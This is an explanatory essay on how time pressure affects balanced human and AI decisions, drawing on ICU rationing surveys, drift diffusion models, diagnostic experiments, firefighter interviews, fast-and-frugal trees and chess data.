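# Human and AI judgement when a balanced decision must be made quickly

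## What is a good decision when time is short?

Emergency doctors, drivers, air-defence crews and people who oversee software agents sometimes have only minutes or seconds to weigh conflicting considerations and decide. Psychologists have long studied such decisions by giving people less time and observing what changes. Computer scientists have studied how long a machine should calculate before it acts. These two lines of research now overlap because AI systems advise some of the people who make these decisions and in some places make the decisions themselves.

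Oerlemans, Wollersheim and colleagues (2016), in *Rationing in the intensive care unit in case of full bed occupancy*, gave Dutch intensive care physicians a typical case. The emergency room asks for a bed for an 18-year-old man with suspected meningitis and sepsis, which can kill within hours, but the intensive care unit is full. Of the 162 physicians who answered, half said their primary responsibility was to the patients already in the unit. Another 40.7% would move out the current patient who would benefit least from staying. The remaining 9.3% would call in more nurses to open an extra bed. Nobody chose to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

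The physicians disagreed about what a hospital owes to whom. Haste does not explain the split, since they were filling in an online questionnaire. Under their professional society's guideline, admitted patients stay unless the newcomer is too unstable to travel, no nearby hospital can provide the care and a current patient can stand the move. Even among physicians who knew the guideline, about 40% answered against it. Scandinavian guidance instead favours the patient who stands to gain most. Oerlemans and colleagues report that when an earlier team put the same case to Scandinavian physicians, none refused the young man and 67% would have transferred somebody out. Only about a fifth of the Dutch physicians replied to the survey, and what doctors write in a questionnaire may differ from what they do on a night shift, but the answers tended to match the national guidelines.

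A *balanced decision* gives each of several competing considerations weight in proportion to its importance in the case, so the weights need not be equal. The physician on the phone has to consider the young man's risk of dying, the danger of moving a current patient, the commitment already made to that patient and the distance to the next free bed. That distance changes the decision one way if the bed is ten minutes away and the other way if it is three hours away.

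Balance is also separate from speed and accuracy. A physician could answer the phone, decide in ten seconds and judge the meningitis correctly, but still make a badly balanced decision by not considering the patient who has to leave.

### Deadlines and the feeling of being rushed

In *Decisions under Time Pressure*, Ordóñez and Benson (1997) studied how deadlines affect risky choices. Later researchers have taken from their work a distinction between time constraints and time pressure. A *time constraint* is any deadline. *Time pressure* exists only when the person feels the deadline is too short for the way they would otherwise decide. A radiologist with ten minutes to read a scan that usually takes her two has a time constraint but no time pressure.

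How much pressure does a given shortage produce? Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, told people how long a task required and how long they would have, asked how pressed they would feel, and compared three formulas with the ratings. The best fit came from the relative difference, which *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives, from a study of 197 participants, as

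TP = J((Tr − Ta) / Tr)

where Tr is the time required, Ta is the time available and J converts the result to the rating scale, for instance 0 to 10. What counts is the missing time as a share of the time needed. Three minutes missing from a six-minute task gives one half. Three minutes missing from an hour's task gives one twentieth, which people would hardly notice. The participants were imagining tasks, though, and a person in the middle of a real emergency may not know how much time the task requires.

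Feeling short of time can by itself make decisions worse. In *Perceived time pressure and the Iowa Gambling Task*, participants played a card game that rewards learning which decks pay off. Those told that the time was typically too short did worse than those told it was typically enough.

Setting a time limit does not guarantee that people will feel pressed for time. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) gave 109 medical students and clinicians three, six or nine minutes to search the medical literature for the answer to a clinical question, then asked whether the time had been enough. Participants answered 41.0% of questions correctly when they had felt high pressure and 64.7% when they had felt little. Some of this gap is probably due to the questions themselves, because a hard question can both feel rushed and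 attract a wrong answer however much time is allowed. Before any searching or timing began, the same people had already done slightly worse on the questions they would later find rushed (30.7% correct against 36.1%).

### How to tell whether a decision was good

Whether the patient lived or the car stopped in time is the most obvious test of a decision, but outcomes depend on luck as well as judgement. They also show only the result of the option that was chosen. If the physician sends the young man to another hospital because the unit is full and he dies there, nobody learns whether he would have lived in the unit.

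In some domains, such as chess, a decision can be judged against a stronger benchmark than its outcome. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, judged moves from more than 12 million online games against Stockfish, a chess program that plays above grandmaster level when it searches 15 moves deep by their count. They could treat its evaluations as correct because chess has a single aim, and every move either raises or lowers the chance of winning. Allocating an ICU bed has no such single aim, so no program can rank patients' claims to it in the same way.

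In medicine, the standard for a good decision is usually expert judgement. For *Impact of nonclinical factors on intensive care unit admission decisions*, Ramos, Ranzani and colleagues (2021) asked eight experienced physicians to judge a set of short patient descriptions. They treated a case as a clear admission or a clear refusal only if more than 80% of the panel agreed. They then gave the cases to 125 Brazilian ICU physicians, whose decisions differed from the panel's about one time in five. One further case was neither a clear admission nor a clear refusal, so they could record the physicians' decisions on it but not mark them right or wrong. An expert rubric is more detailed than a yes-or-no key, because it lists the considerations that a competent decider should notice and gives marks for how well the decision handles each.

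The remaining test is whether people weigh considerations consistently, which researchers check by varying something that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the choice changes. In another of Ramos and colleagues' scenarios, the last bed could go to an urgent patient or to a patient without symptoms awaiting planned aortic surgery. The odds of choosing the surgical patient were about five times as high among physicians who had to assign a free bed as among those who could cancel that patient's existing booking. The comparison is imperfect because the second group had two urgent patients to choose from and the first had one, and the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to almost 20. But the medical case for the planned operation was the same in both versions.

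Expert rubrics and consistency tests matter most where no single right answer exists, because judging a decision by outcomes or benchmarks requires agreement on what counts as success. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) separates decisions that involve factual uncertainty from those that involve ethical trade-offs. More facts will settle whether the young man has meningitis, but not whether a duty to admitted patients outweighs a larger benefit to somebody else. Experts can still use a rubric to check whether the physician considered the danger of transport, and a consistency test can show whether she would decide the same way if the two patients swapped places in the list. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) names three principles that compete in such cases (produce the most benefit, treat people equally, put the worst off first) and notes that in studies of kidney allocation, individual people's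 answers vary widely and are unstable. A consistency test is the only one of these methods that would detect that instability.

Neither measure is neutral. A Dutch panel and a Scandinavian panel would probably write different rubrics for the full ICU and mark down each other's doctors. A decider can also be consistent but always give one consideration too much weight. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas (2026)* tested large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that produce an answer piece by piece, on ethical choices in the care of rare diseases. The models converged on distributing resources equally, and may have consistently given too little weight to how ill each patient was.

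### What another second of thought is worth

A decision-maker who is short of time must first decide whether to keep thinking. The standard answer in computer science, which goes back to work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald around 1990, is to stop and act when no further computation has a positive value. *Learning to select computations (2017)* defines that value as the expected improvement in decision quality minus a penalty for the computing required. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models (2024)* applies the same rule to LLMs.

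Suppose a right decision earns 100 points, a wrong one earns none, and each second of delay loses a fixed number of points. The chance of being right is 60% immediately, 80% after 10 seconds and 90% after 60 seconds. The expected value of a decision is 100 times the chance of being right, minus the points lost to delay.

| Cost of delay per second | Decide at once | Decide after 10 seconds | Decide after 60 seconds |
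|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 79 | **84** |
| 1 | 60 | **70** | 30 |
| 3 | **60** | 50 | −90 |

The decider is equally skilled in every row, but the best moment to act moves from a minute to ten seconds to immediately as the penalty for delay rises. The first ten seconds raise the expected score by 20 points, or 2 a second, and the next fifty raise it by only 10, or 0.2 a second. Of these three moments, the full minute is therefore best only when each second of delay lowers the score by less than 0.2 points. Ten seconds is best when the penalty is between 0.2 and 2 points a second, and acting immediately is best above 2. In the bottom row, the person who takes a minute has the lowest expected score, but a comparison of accuracy alone would rank that person first for being right nine times out of ten.

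In practice, the harm caused by delay seldom grows at a constant rate, and someone has to quantify it. Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) did so for emergency medicine in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a paper that dates from 1991. They asked a physician to imagine that he had an acute illness and to choose between treatment at a certain time and a cure that would work instantly but carried some chance of killing him painlessly. The risk of death at which he had no preference measured how bad it was to be treated at that time. Repeating the question for later times gave the harm from each delay in *micromorts*, or one-in-a-million chances of death.

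Their program, Protos, used these figures to decide when to stop calculating. In one simplified case, a patient had either a life-threatening breathing disorder, which called for dangerous ventilation therapy, or a minor reaction. Protos calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of the severe disorder, narrowed them step by step, and compared them with the threshold above which ventilation was the better choice. The threshold rose as time passed because late treatment did less good. After 20 seconds, the program estimated that more calculation would no longer justify the delay, and it recommended against ventilation. The complete calculation, run afterwards, led to the same recommendation. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful and changed nothing else, Protos continued for 40 seconds, until the upper bound fell below the threshold and further calculation could not change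 the recommendation.

These were demonstrations on simplified cases, and Rutledge himself was the emergency physician who supplied the numbers. His role matters for balance because the calculation can determine how long to think only after someone has decided what a good result is worth and how bad each kind of error is. A physician with different priorities would give Protos different numbers, and it would stop at a different moment and perhaps recommend a different treatment.

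People seem to follow something like the rule without doing the arithmetic, at least in chess. Russek and colleagues measured how much a player's chance of winning would improve if they played the move favoured by a deep search instead of the one that looks best at a glance. In ten-minute games, players spent on average about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when that improvement was 0.4 than when it was zero. Stronger players matched their time to the improvement more closely, though the difference was modest. Players also slowed down when the alternatives looked close, even in positions where a deep search would have confirmed their first idea. This is sensible, because they can't know in advance whether more thought will change their move.

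Further thought is useful only if it could change the decision, so a long deliberation between two evenly matched claims takes time and adds very little. Scully, Goldberg and Sade (2025), in *Who gets the last bed in the intensive care unit*, describe two cancer patients whose operations both require an ICU stay when a trauma case has left only one bed free. The patients' medical claims are close to equal. Scully argues at length for one patient and Goldberg for the other, and Sade concludes that the physician in charge might reasonably toss a coin.

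### Who decides, and on what clock

An AI system's *latency*, the time between receiving the facts and returning a decision, is the counterpart of a person's thinking time. An LLM's latency grows with the length of its answer. A *reasoning model* is an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, which usually improves accuracy but takes longer, so the table above applies to it directly. Developers can shorten the reasoning, and *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World (2025)* found that nearly all the models it tested also wrote less when the prompt expressed urgency. This does not show that they can track time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues (2026)*, LLM negotiators coped much better with a limit on the number of turns than with a limit in seconds.

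People and AI systems can divide a decision between them in several ways. In an ICU, for example, the physician may assign beds alone, or a program may assign them by itself. The physician may also decide after reading a program's recommendation, but the seconds spent reading add to the delay, and *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making (2013)* treats the benefit of an action as shrinking while the person at the screen decides. Or the program may assign the beds while the physician watches and steps in when it errs. A mistaken recommendation does harm only if the physician follows it, whereas a supervised program's mistake does harm unless the physician notices it in time. Showing that a program gives good advice therefore takes different evidence from showing that a physician can supervise it well.

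The time available limits which of these arrangements are possible. A car's automatic brake has milliseconds to act, and a person needs roughly a fifth of a second just to react to a light, so the manufacturer has to decide months earlier how to weigh the passenger's safety against that of the driver behind. With a few seconds, a trained person can recognise a situation and act, or glance at a one-line warning, but cannot read an argument. With several minutes, the physician can phone the next hospital, read a recommendation and disagree with it. A model that takes 40 seconds to answer could help with the decision about the bed, but is too slow for braking.

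## What does time pressure do to human judgement?

People in a hurry may decide on less evidence, which makes mistakes more likely. They may also leave out some considerations, which can unbalance a decision even if they get every fact right. Psychologists have mostly studied these effects separately, the first with simple tasks with a correct answer and the second with choices between options that are each better in some respect.

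### Settling for less evidence

The standard account of simple decisions is the *drift diffusion model*. For example, a person might watch dots on a screen, some moving together and the rest at random, and have to say whether the general movement is to the left or the right. The model represents the evidence so far as a running total that starts at zero. Evidence for "right" raises the total and evidence for "left" lowers it. On average the total moves towards the correct answer at a speed called the drift rate, v, which is higher when the task is easier. Random noise of size s also pushes it up and down. The person answers when the total reaches +a ("right") or −a ("left"), where a is called the threshold. An error happens when noise carries the total to the wrong threshold first.

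In the usual reading of the model, which *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* sets out, the difficulty of the task determines the drift rate, and an instruction to be quick or careful changes the threshold. Hurrying therefore means accepting a smaller lead for one answer over the other. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) gives exact formulas for what this costs:

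error rate = 1 / (1 + exp(2va/s²))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

Here tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in brackets grows. With v and s both set to 1, and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

| Threshold a | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2% |

Halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 saves about 70% of the time but more than doubles the errors. Doubling it from 1 to 2 removes most of the errors but takes two and a half times as long.

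Lowering the threshold can be a sound response to time pressure. In *The Physics of Optimal Decision Making*, Bogacz, Brown and colleagues (2006) proved that the procedure in the model is the most accurate possible at a given speed. They also showed that, for several ways of scoring the results, such as correct answers per minute, some threshold gives the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. Somebody who merely feels rushed, however, might make the mistake of lowering the threshold further than the real deadline requires.

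Hurry may also worsen the evidence people gather. In *Dissociable mechanisms of speed-accuracy tradeoff during visual perceptual learning*, participants judged moving dots over several training sessions and were told to prioritise sometimes speed and sometimes accuracy. Stressing speed lowered the threshold throughout training. Early on, it also lowered the drift rate, meaning that people collected poorer evidence as well as less of it, but this effect disappeared with practice. *Autistic and non-autistic children's perceptual decision-making in visual orientation and motion tasks* found no such effect on drift rate. Children told to be fast lowered their thresholds and spent less time on steps outside the decision, such as taking in the picture and pressing the button. If the first result holds more widely, hurry should do the most harm to people who are new to a task.

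### Leaving considerations out

The dots differ in only one relevant way, but a physician choosing a hospital for a patient has to compare several things at once, and can save time by ignoring some of them.

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988) studied how people choose under time pressure. Participants chose between gambles whose payoffs and probabilities were hidden in boxes on a computer screen, and the computer recorded which boxes they opened, in what order and for how long. With 25 seconds to choose, people mainly read faster, and to some extent skipped less important boxes. With 15 seconds, they did both and also changed strategy, tending to compare all the gambles on one feature at a time instead of examining one gamble completely before turning to the next.

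The change of strategy is sensible. Suppose the physician from the full intensive care unit has to send the young man with suspected meningitis elsewhere, and two hospitals have a bed. She scores each from 0 to 10 on three considerations:

| Consideration | Weight | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise in sepsis | 0.40 | 8 | 6 |
| Safety of the journey | 0.35 | 3 | 7 |
| Nurses on duty tonight | 0.25 | 3 | 6 |
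| **Weighted total** | | **5.0** | **6.35** |

If she looks up all three facts about hospital A first and runs out of time, she knows nothing about hospital B and cannot compare the two. Comparing both on expertise first gives her at least one reason for her choice whenever time runs out.

That reason may still be a bad one. Full weighing favours hospital B, but a physician who compares only expertise picks hospital A, because it scores 8 to hospital B's 6. If she had also compared the journeys, she would have picked hospital B, which leads by 4.85 to 4.25 on the two considerations together. She is right that hospital A has more expertise, but she has given expertise all of the weight when it deserved 40%.

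Payne, Bettman and Johnson also simulated such shortcuts on a computer. Under a tight deadline, simple rules that could be finished in time often chose better options than a full weighing that was cut short. So it is fairer to compare a hurried person's shortcut with what they could have done in the time available, which is often less than a full weighing.

Besides focusing on the most important consideration, hurried people tend to look for reasons to say no. *The Harassed Decision Maker* (Wright, 1974) found that people under heavy time pressure used fewer attributes and relied more on the unfavourable ones, according to *Impact of a Search Engine on Clinical Decisions* (van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2019). This habit helps in the example above, where a physician who rules out any hospital with a score below 4 rejects hospital A and chooses hospital B. But the same rule would reject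 a third hospital that scored 9, 9 and 3, even though its total of 7.5 is higher than B's. Because a shortcut works for some sets of options and fails for others, a researcher can't tell from a few good choices whether somebody weighed everything properly.

In 1993, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published *decision field theory*, which combines the two accounts. As in the drift diffusion model, a preference builds up until it reaches a threshold. As attention moves from one consideration to another, each pushes the preference towards the option that does better on it. People attend to more important considerations more often.

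In a simplified version of the theory, suppose hospital A is ahead by 2 points on expertise, while hospital B is ahead by 4 on the journey and by 3 on nurses. The physician's attention lands on one consideration at a time, at random, with a 40% chance of expertise, 35% of the journey and 25% of nurses. She keeps a running total, in which leads for one hospital offset leads for the other. If a lead of 2 points is enough for her, the first consideration she thinks of decides her choice, and she picks hospital A 40% of the time. If she waits for a lead of 6 points, she picks it only about 10% of the time. The lower threshold makes her decide faster and on fewer considerations, even though she never deliberately chooses to ignore the journey. The full theory adds details such as the fading of earlier impressions.

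When people choose among three options, they often favour one that is moderately good in every respect over two that are each extreme. Experimenters have found that time pressure weakens this preference for the compromise. This fits decision field theory, which implies that the preference needs time to build up. If people chose the middle option as a quick way to avoid thinking, they would choose it more often under time pressure.

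Evidence from medical practice is thinner. Van der Vegt and colleagues describe a study by Tsiga and colleagues of 34 general practitioners in Greece, who asked fewer questions about symptoms and examined patients less thoroughly in the scenarios they handled under time pressure. But *Tracing the decision-making process of physicians with a Decision Process Matrix* reconstructed how residents (doctors in specialist training) had reached their diagnoses in 55 cases, and in the 11 where they had felt pressed for time, they looked for 8.1 pieces of information on average, against 7.9 in the others. Eleven cases are too few to rule out that time pressure narrows the search for information. The study also did not assign time pressure at random, so residents may have felt rushed in the cases where there was more to find out.

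Doctors describe another kind of narrowing, in which they focus on their sickest patients and neglect the rest. Dalal Alqahtani held discussions with 17 internal medicine residents for a doctoral thesis on time pressure. One resident said that when short of time they concentrated on the sick patients, then discovered the next day what had gone wrong with the stable ones. Another said they sometimes prescribed paracetamol without assessing the patient's pain. The sickest patients should get more attention, but leaving almost none for the others is a failure of balance. These accounts are recollections that nobody checked against the patients' records.

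### Do rushed doctors make more diagnostic errors?

Several studies have tested how time pressure affects diagnosis, with conflicting results. In *Does time pressure have a negative effect on diagnostic accuracy?*, Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2016) randomly divided senior residents at three Saudi hospitals into two groups and gave both the same eight written cases. After each diagnosis, one group saw two bars showing the cases and time left, with messages such as "Necessary to speed up, much behind schedule". The feedback was unrelated to the residents' actual speed, and there was no time limit.

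The analysis covered 42 residents. The 23 who believed they were behind took 96 seconds per case, while the other 19 took 152. On a scale where 1 means every diagnosis was correct, the first group scored 0.33 and the second scored 0.51, so the first group made about 37% more errors.

One of the cases shows how hurry might cause such errors. A 38-year-old man who has had ulcerative colitis for 12 years arrives with bloody diarrhoea and abdominal pain, and a hurried reader could attribute the symptoms to that disease. The correct diagnosis is pseudomembranous colitis, a bowel infection that can follow antibiotics, and the case description includes six days of the antibiotic erythromycin before the diarrhoea began.

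Two Canadian-led teams had found no such loss of accuracy. *How Do Contexts Affect Physicians' Clinical Reasoning?* (Mason, Locke and colleagues, 2020) reviews both experiments. Norman and colleagues asked some of their 204 physicians to work quickly but accurately, with a clock on the screen, and asked the rest to be thorough. The quick group took about 30% less time, and both groups diagnosed roughly 45% of the cases correctly. Monteiro and colleagues gave similar instructions to 46 emergency physicians and 152 less experienced doctors, and asked the fast group to imagine being in a busy emergency department. The fast group took 55 seconds per case and the slow group took 73, but their accuracy did not differ.

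One explanation is that an instruction to hurry has less effect than the feeling of being late. Norman and colleagues mentioned accuracy twice in their instructions to the quick group. Alqahtani and colleagues mentioned speed six times and accuracy once, and then told the residents after every case how they were doing. A doctor told to be quick but accurate can stop speeding up when accuracy starts to suffer, but one who seems to be falling further behind after every case has no such stopping point.

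Alqahtani's other experiments support this explanation. In *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians' Diagnostic Performance* (2016), Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues showed 37 residents the two bars but no written messages. The bars alone did not make the residents significantly faster, and accuracy stayed the same. When Alqahtani, Rotgans and colleagues (2018) restored the messages in a study of 75 residents, the residents again worked faster and made more errors.

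| Experiment | How the researchers created hurry | Seconds per case, hurried and unhurried | Accuracy, hurried and unhurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 residents | Bars only | 97 and 108 (simple cases); 191 and 205 (complex cases) | 0.80 and 0.81 (simple cases); 0.25 and 0.26 (complex cases) |
| 42 residents | Bars and messages | 96 and 152 | 0.33 and 0.51 |
| 75 residents | Bars and messages | 86 and 182 | 0.44 and 0.53 |
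| 204 physicians | Instruction and clock | About 30% less time | No significant difference |
| 198 physicians | Instruction | 55 and 73 | No significant difference |

The number of seconds can't explain the pattern by itself. The residents who made more errors under pressure spent longer on each case than even the slow group in Monteiro's experiment, although the cases differed between the studies, so the seconds aren't strictly comparable. The proportions are consistent with the formula for time pressure in the previous section, which treats the missing time as a share of the time needed. The residents in the two experiments with messages took 37% and 53% less time than their colleagues, while Monteiro's fast group took about 25% less.

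Besides shortening the time, the false messages told residents that they were doing badly, which could itself hurt performance through discouragement or worry. In the 2018 experiment, the pressured group reported more stress, 5.8 against 4.7 on a nine-point scale. When later asked which other diagnoses had crossed their minds, the pressured residents also named fewer plausible ones, 0.37 per case against 0.51. Alqahtani and colleagues conclude that stress and the shortage of alternatives explain the errors. They could not test this, however, because their statistical model left out accuracy, which they had measured before stress and alternatives. In the model, residents who felt more stress did not think of fewer alternatives. That fits the idea that hurry narrows a doctor's thinking directly, although residents who had spent less time on a case may also have remembered less about it afterwards.

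The difficulty of the cases may matter too. Alqahtani proposes that hurry does harm only when a case is neither obvious nor hopeless and the doctor has moderate experience. The drift diffusion model predicts the same effect of difficulty. If the evidence is uninformative, the drift rate is zero and half the answers are wrong at any threshold. At a drift rate of 1, halving the threshold from 1 to 0.5 adds 15 percentage points of error, as in the table above. At a drift rate of 4, where the answer is nearly obvious, it adds less than two percentage points. A diagnosis isn't a choice between two answers, so these figures don't apply to it, but the same reasoning does, because more time helps only if there is something left to work out.

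The direct evidence for this window is weak. When Alqahtani and colleagues looked at only the four hardest cases, the difference between the groups was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), though using half the cases makes any difference harder to detect. The difference also disappeared among the more experienced half of the residents, but that comparison rests on about 20 people. The researchers chose both analyses after seeing the main result. The next section covers whether experience protects doctors from hurry.

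*The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021) reports another experiment that often comes up in this debate, although it didn't test time pressure. The researchers randomly assigned different practice cases to 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States, hoping that a recent example would mislead them when they saw a similar patient with another disease. It didn't, so the researchers instead compared the time residents spent on correct and incorrect diagnoses. Correct diagnoses took 115 seconds on average and incorrect ones took 129. The pattern held when the researchers compared each resident's own answers with one another, so it isn't only because some doctors are both faster and more accurate.

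This result shows that fast diagnoses are not usually careless, but it doesn't show that doctors can safely be hurried, because the residents chose their own pace. Staal and colleagues suggest that easy cases may explain part of the difference, and the drift diffusion model shows how. At a threshold of 1, an easy case with a drift rate of 2 takes 0.48 units of time and goes wrong 2% of the time. A hard case with a drift rate of 0.5 takes 0.92 units and goes wrong 27% of the time. The quick answers are more accurate because the cases are easier, but hurrying both decisions by halving the threshold would raise the error rates to 12% and 38%.

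The experiments make it likely that doctors in training diagnose less accurately under time pressure that they feel strongly, and that a mild instruction to work faster often doesn't have this effect. The evidence for the first claim comes from two fairly small experiments by one group, which used written cases and false feedback. All of these studies scored diagnoses against a correct answer, so they don't show whether rushed doctors also give too little weight to a patient's wishes or the needs of the next patient.

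### Does hurry make people more cooperative?

Some economic games come closer to measuring how much weight people give to competing interests, because players must set their own interest against other people's. In the game used in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012), four strangers each receive some money and decide how much to put into a common pool. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally among the four. A player who contributes a dollar therefore gets back only 50 cents of it, but if all four contribute everything, they all double their money.

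Players who had to decide within 10 seconds contributed more than players who had to wait at least 10 seconds. Rand and colleagues concluded that people's first impulse is to cooperate and that reflection makes them more selfish. If so, time pressure would predictably shift the balance of a decision toward cooperation, which many people would welcome.

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) tested the claim in a Registered Replication Report, in which 21 laboratories ran the same experiment from a plan published in advance. When they included everyone they had assigned to a condition, the hurried players contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the delayed players, practically no difference. In the original data, the same calculation shows that the hurried players contributed 8.6 points more.

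They also repeated the original analysis, which left out players who had missed their time limit, and the hurried players then appeared to contribute about 10 points more than the others. But 66% of the hurried players had taken longer than 10 seconds, while only 7.5% of the others had failed to wait, so this analysis compared the quickest third of the hurried group with nearly all of the other group.

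Such a comparison can show an effect where none exists. Suppose there are 100 players in each group, and exactly half would contribute everything and half nothing, whatever the time limit. In the hurried group only 34 answer in time, and 20 of them are contributors, because people who find the choice easy tend to be generous. The researchers then find 59% contributing under pressure and 50% after a delay, although the pressure has changed nobody's decision. Much as with the residents' quick diagnoses, the people or cases that produce fast answers differ from the rest before anybody is hurried.

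The replication also has a weakness, because most players in the hurried group missed the time limit. Many of them may have decided under little pressure, which would dilute any real effect on the others when the group was averaged. A modest effect of severe pressure therefore remains possible, but this larger experiment gives no good reason to expect that hurrying people will make them more generous or more selfish.

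## When is a fast human judgement as good as a slow one?

The diagnostic experiments provide little evidence about whether experience protects people from the effects of hurrying, because that comparison relied on about 20 residents. Better evidence comes from occupations where experienced people routinely decide fast, and from chess, where a computer can grade every decision.

### Recognising a situation instead of comparing options

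For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 firefighters, with 23 years' experience on average, about incidents they had commanded. Each described one unusual incident from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over the moments when the commander could have acted differently, 156 in all. The researchers found signs that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of these moments. In over 80%, the commander had recognised a familiar type of situation and taken the action that normally goes with it. Kahneman and Klein recall in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that the team had expected commanders to choose between two options.

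Klein and his colleagues called this a *recognition-primed decision*. Suppose a commander arrives at a house with smoke coming from the kitchen. She recognises an ordinary kitchen fire and thinks of one action, taking a hose in through the front door. She imagines doing it and notices that the crew would block the stairs, where somebody may be trying to get out. If she can fix the plan by sending a second crew to the bedroom window, she gives the order. Otherwise, she imagines the next action that comes to mind. She never ranks a list of options, so she can act as soon as one seems good enough.

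The interviews are good evidence that commanders remember their decisions this way. The interviewers asked first about deliberate comparison and looked for another explanation only when they found no sign of it, so their questions probably didn't lead the commanders to this answer. But the percentages depend on what counts as a decision, and Klein and colleagues call that part of their analysis "largely inferential", because the commanders rarely saw themselves as choosing between alternatives. A commander may also have compared options too quickly to notice or remember doing so.

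The interviews can't show that the decisions were as good as slower ones would have been, because nobody measured what the alternatives would have achieved. They also can't show that the decisions were balanced. A commander who stops at the first workable action may never think of another that is fairer to both the people in the house and her own crew.

### When to trust an intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting mistakes in intuitive judgement, while Klein documented its successes. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer *valid cues*, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The person must also have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker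 players, for example, can learn to recognise good bets even though they will lose some of them.

Neonatal intensive care nurses meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses also get feedback soon, because the baby's condition and later tests show whether they were right.

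Stock picking doesn't meet the first condition. If public information reliably predicted that a share would rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Traders therefore have no reliable cues to learn, even though they get plenty of practice and can see prices change by the second.

Intensive care physicians meet the conditions for some of their judgements but not others. A physician can usually learn from laboratory tests whether she was right to suspect meningitis. She gets no such feedback on whether she gave the right weight to her duty towards patients already in the unit, so experience may make her faster at that part of the decision without making her better at it. Kahneman and Klein call such mixed skill *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule in most professions.

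People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them and made his predictions come true.

Long experience doesn't help much in a new situation. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, cite the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214, whose pilots had 26,000 flight hours between them but did not recognise that the aircraft was outside the limits for a safe approach. One analysis they cite suggests that training on typical events may leave pilots unprepared for unusual ones. Some emergencies, such as the missile warning that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had to judge in 1983, are so rare that nobody can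 practise on real examples.

People can't reliably pick out their good intuitions by how sure they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, even when that information is flimsy. Someone in a hurry therefore needs to know beforehand which kinds of quick judgement they usually get right.

### Deciding with very few questions

When the people on duty lack that record, somebody can prepare a simple procedure for them in advance. A *fast-and-frugal tree* is a short series of questions that the decider asks in a fixed order. At least one answer to each question ends the process with a decision, and both answers to the last question do. Lee Green and David Mehr published a well-known example in 1997, for deciding whether a patient who may have a heart problem needs the coronary care unit:

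1. Does the heart's electrical trace show a change in the section called the ST segment? If so, send the patient to coronary care. If not, ask question 2.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If not, give the patient a regular bed. If so, ask question 3.
3. Does the patient have any of five other warning signs? If so, send the patient to coronary care. If not, give the patient a regular bed.

A patient with an ST change goes to coronary care after one question, whatever the other answers would have been. A patient with chest pain but nothing else gets a regular bed after three questions.

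The tree always gives the same result as a points system that awards 4 points for an ST change, 2 for chest pain and 1 if any of the other signs is present, and sends everyone with at least 3 points to coronary care. If those points reflect how much each finding matters, skipping questions does not make the decision worse, because the later answers could never reverse it. The physician choosing between two hospitals in the previous section could not safely stop after considering expertise, because the other considerations together could outweigh it.

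Ignoring information also does little harm when the later answers would usually agree with the first, or when there are few past cases to learn from. A method that uses every available fact has to estimate how much each one matters, and with few cases those estimates may reflect coincidences rather than real patterns. In simulations published in 2011, Luan, Schooler and Gigerenzer found that trees did best against more complicated methods when there were fewer than about 80 cases to learn from.

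The designer of a tree also chooses which mistake it will make more often. Green and Mehr's tree puts an exit to coronary care first, so it errs towards admitting patients who don't need that care. If the tree instead sent every patient without an ST change straight to a regular bed, fewer patients would occupy coronary care unnecessarily, but it would miss more of the dangerous cases. The designer can take weeks to decide how to balance these two errors, and the doctor on duty then only has to answer the tree's questions.

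### Do faster chess moves tend to be better?

Chess meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The rules never change, and professionals have played and reviewed thousands of games. If fast judgement can match slow judgement anywhere, it should do so among strong chess players.

In the working paper *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) studied 80,359 moves from chess games in which each player had at least two hours. All the players had Elo ratings of at least 2,500, which is grandmaster level. They spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a move and found the best one 56.5% of the time. After adjustments for difficulty, the chance of finding the best move was about 1.6 percentage points lower for each extra minute of thought.

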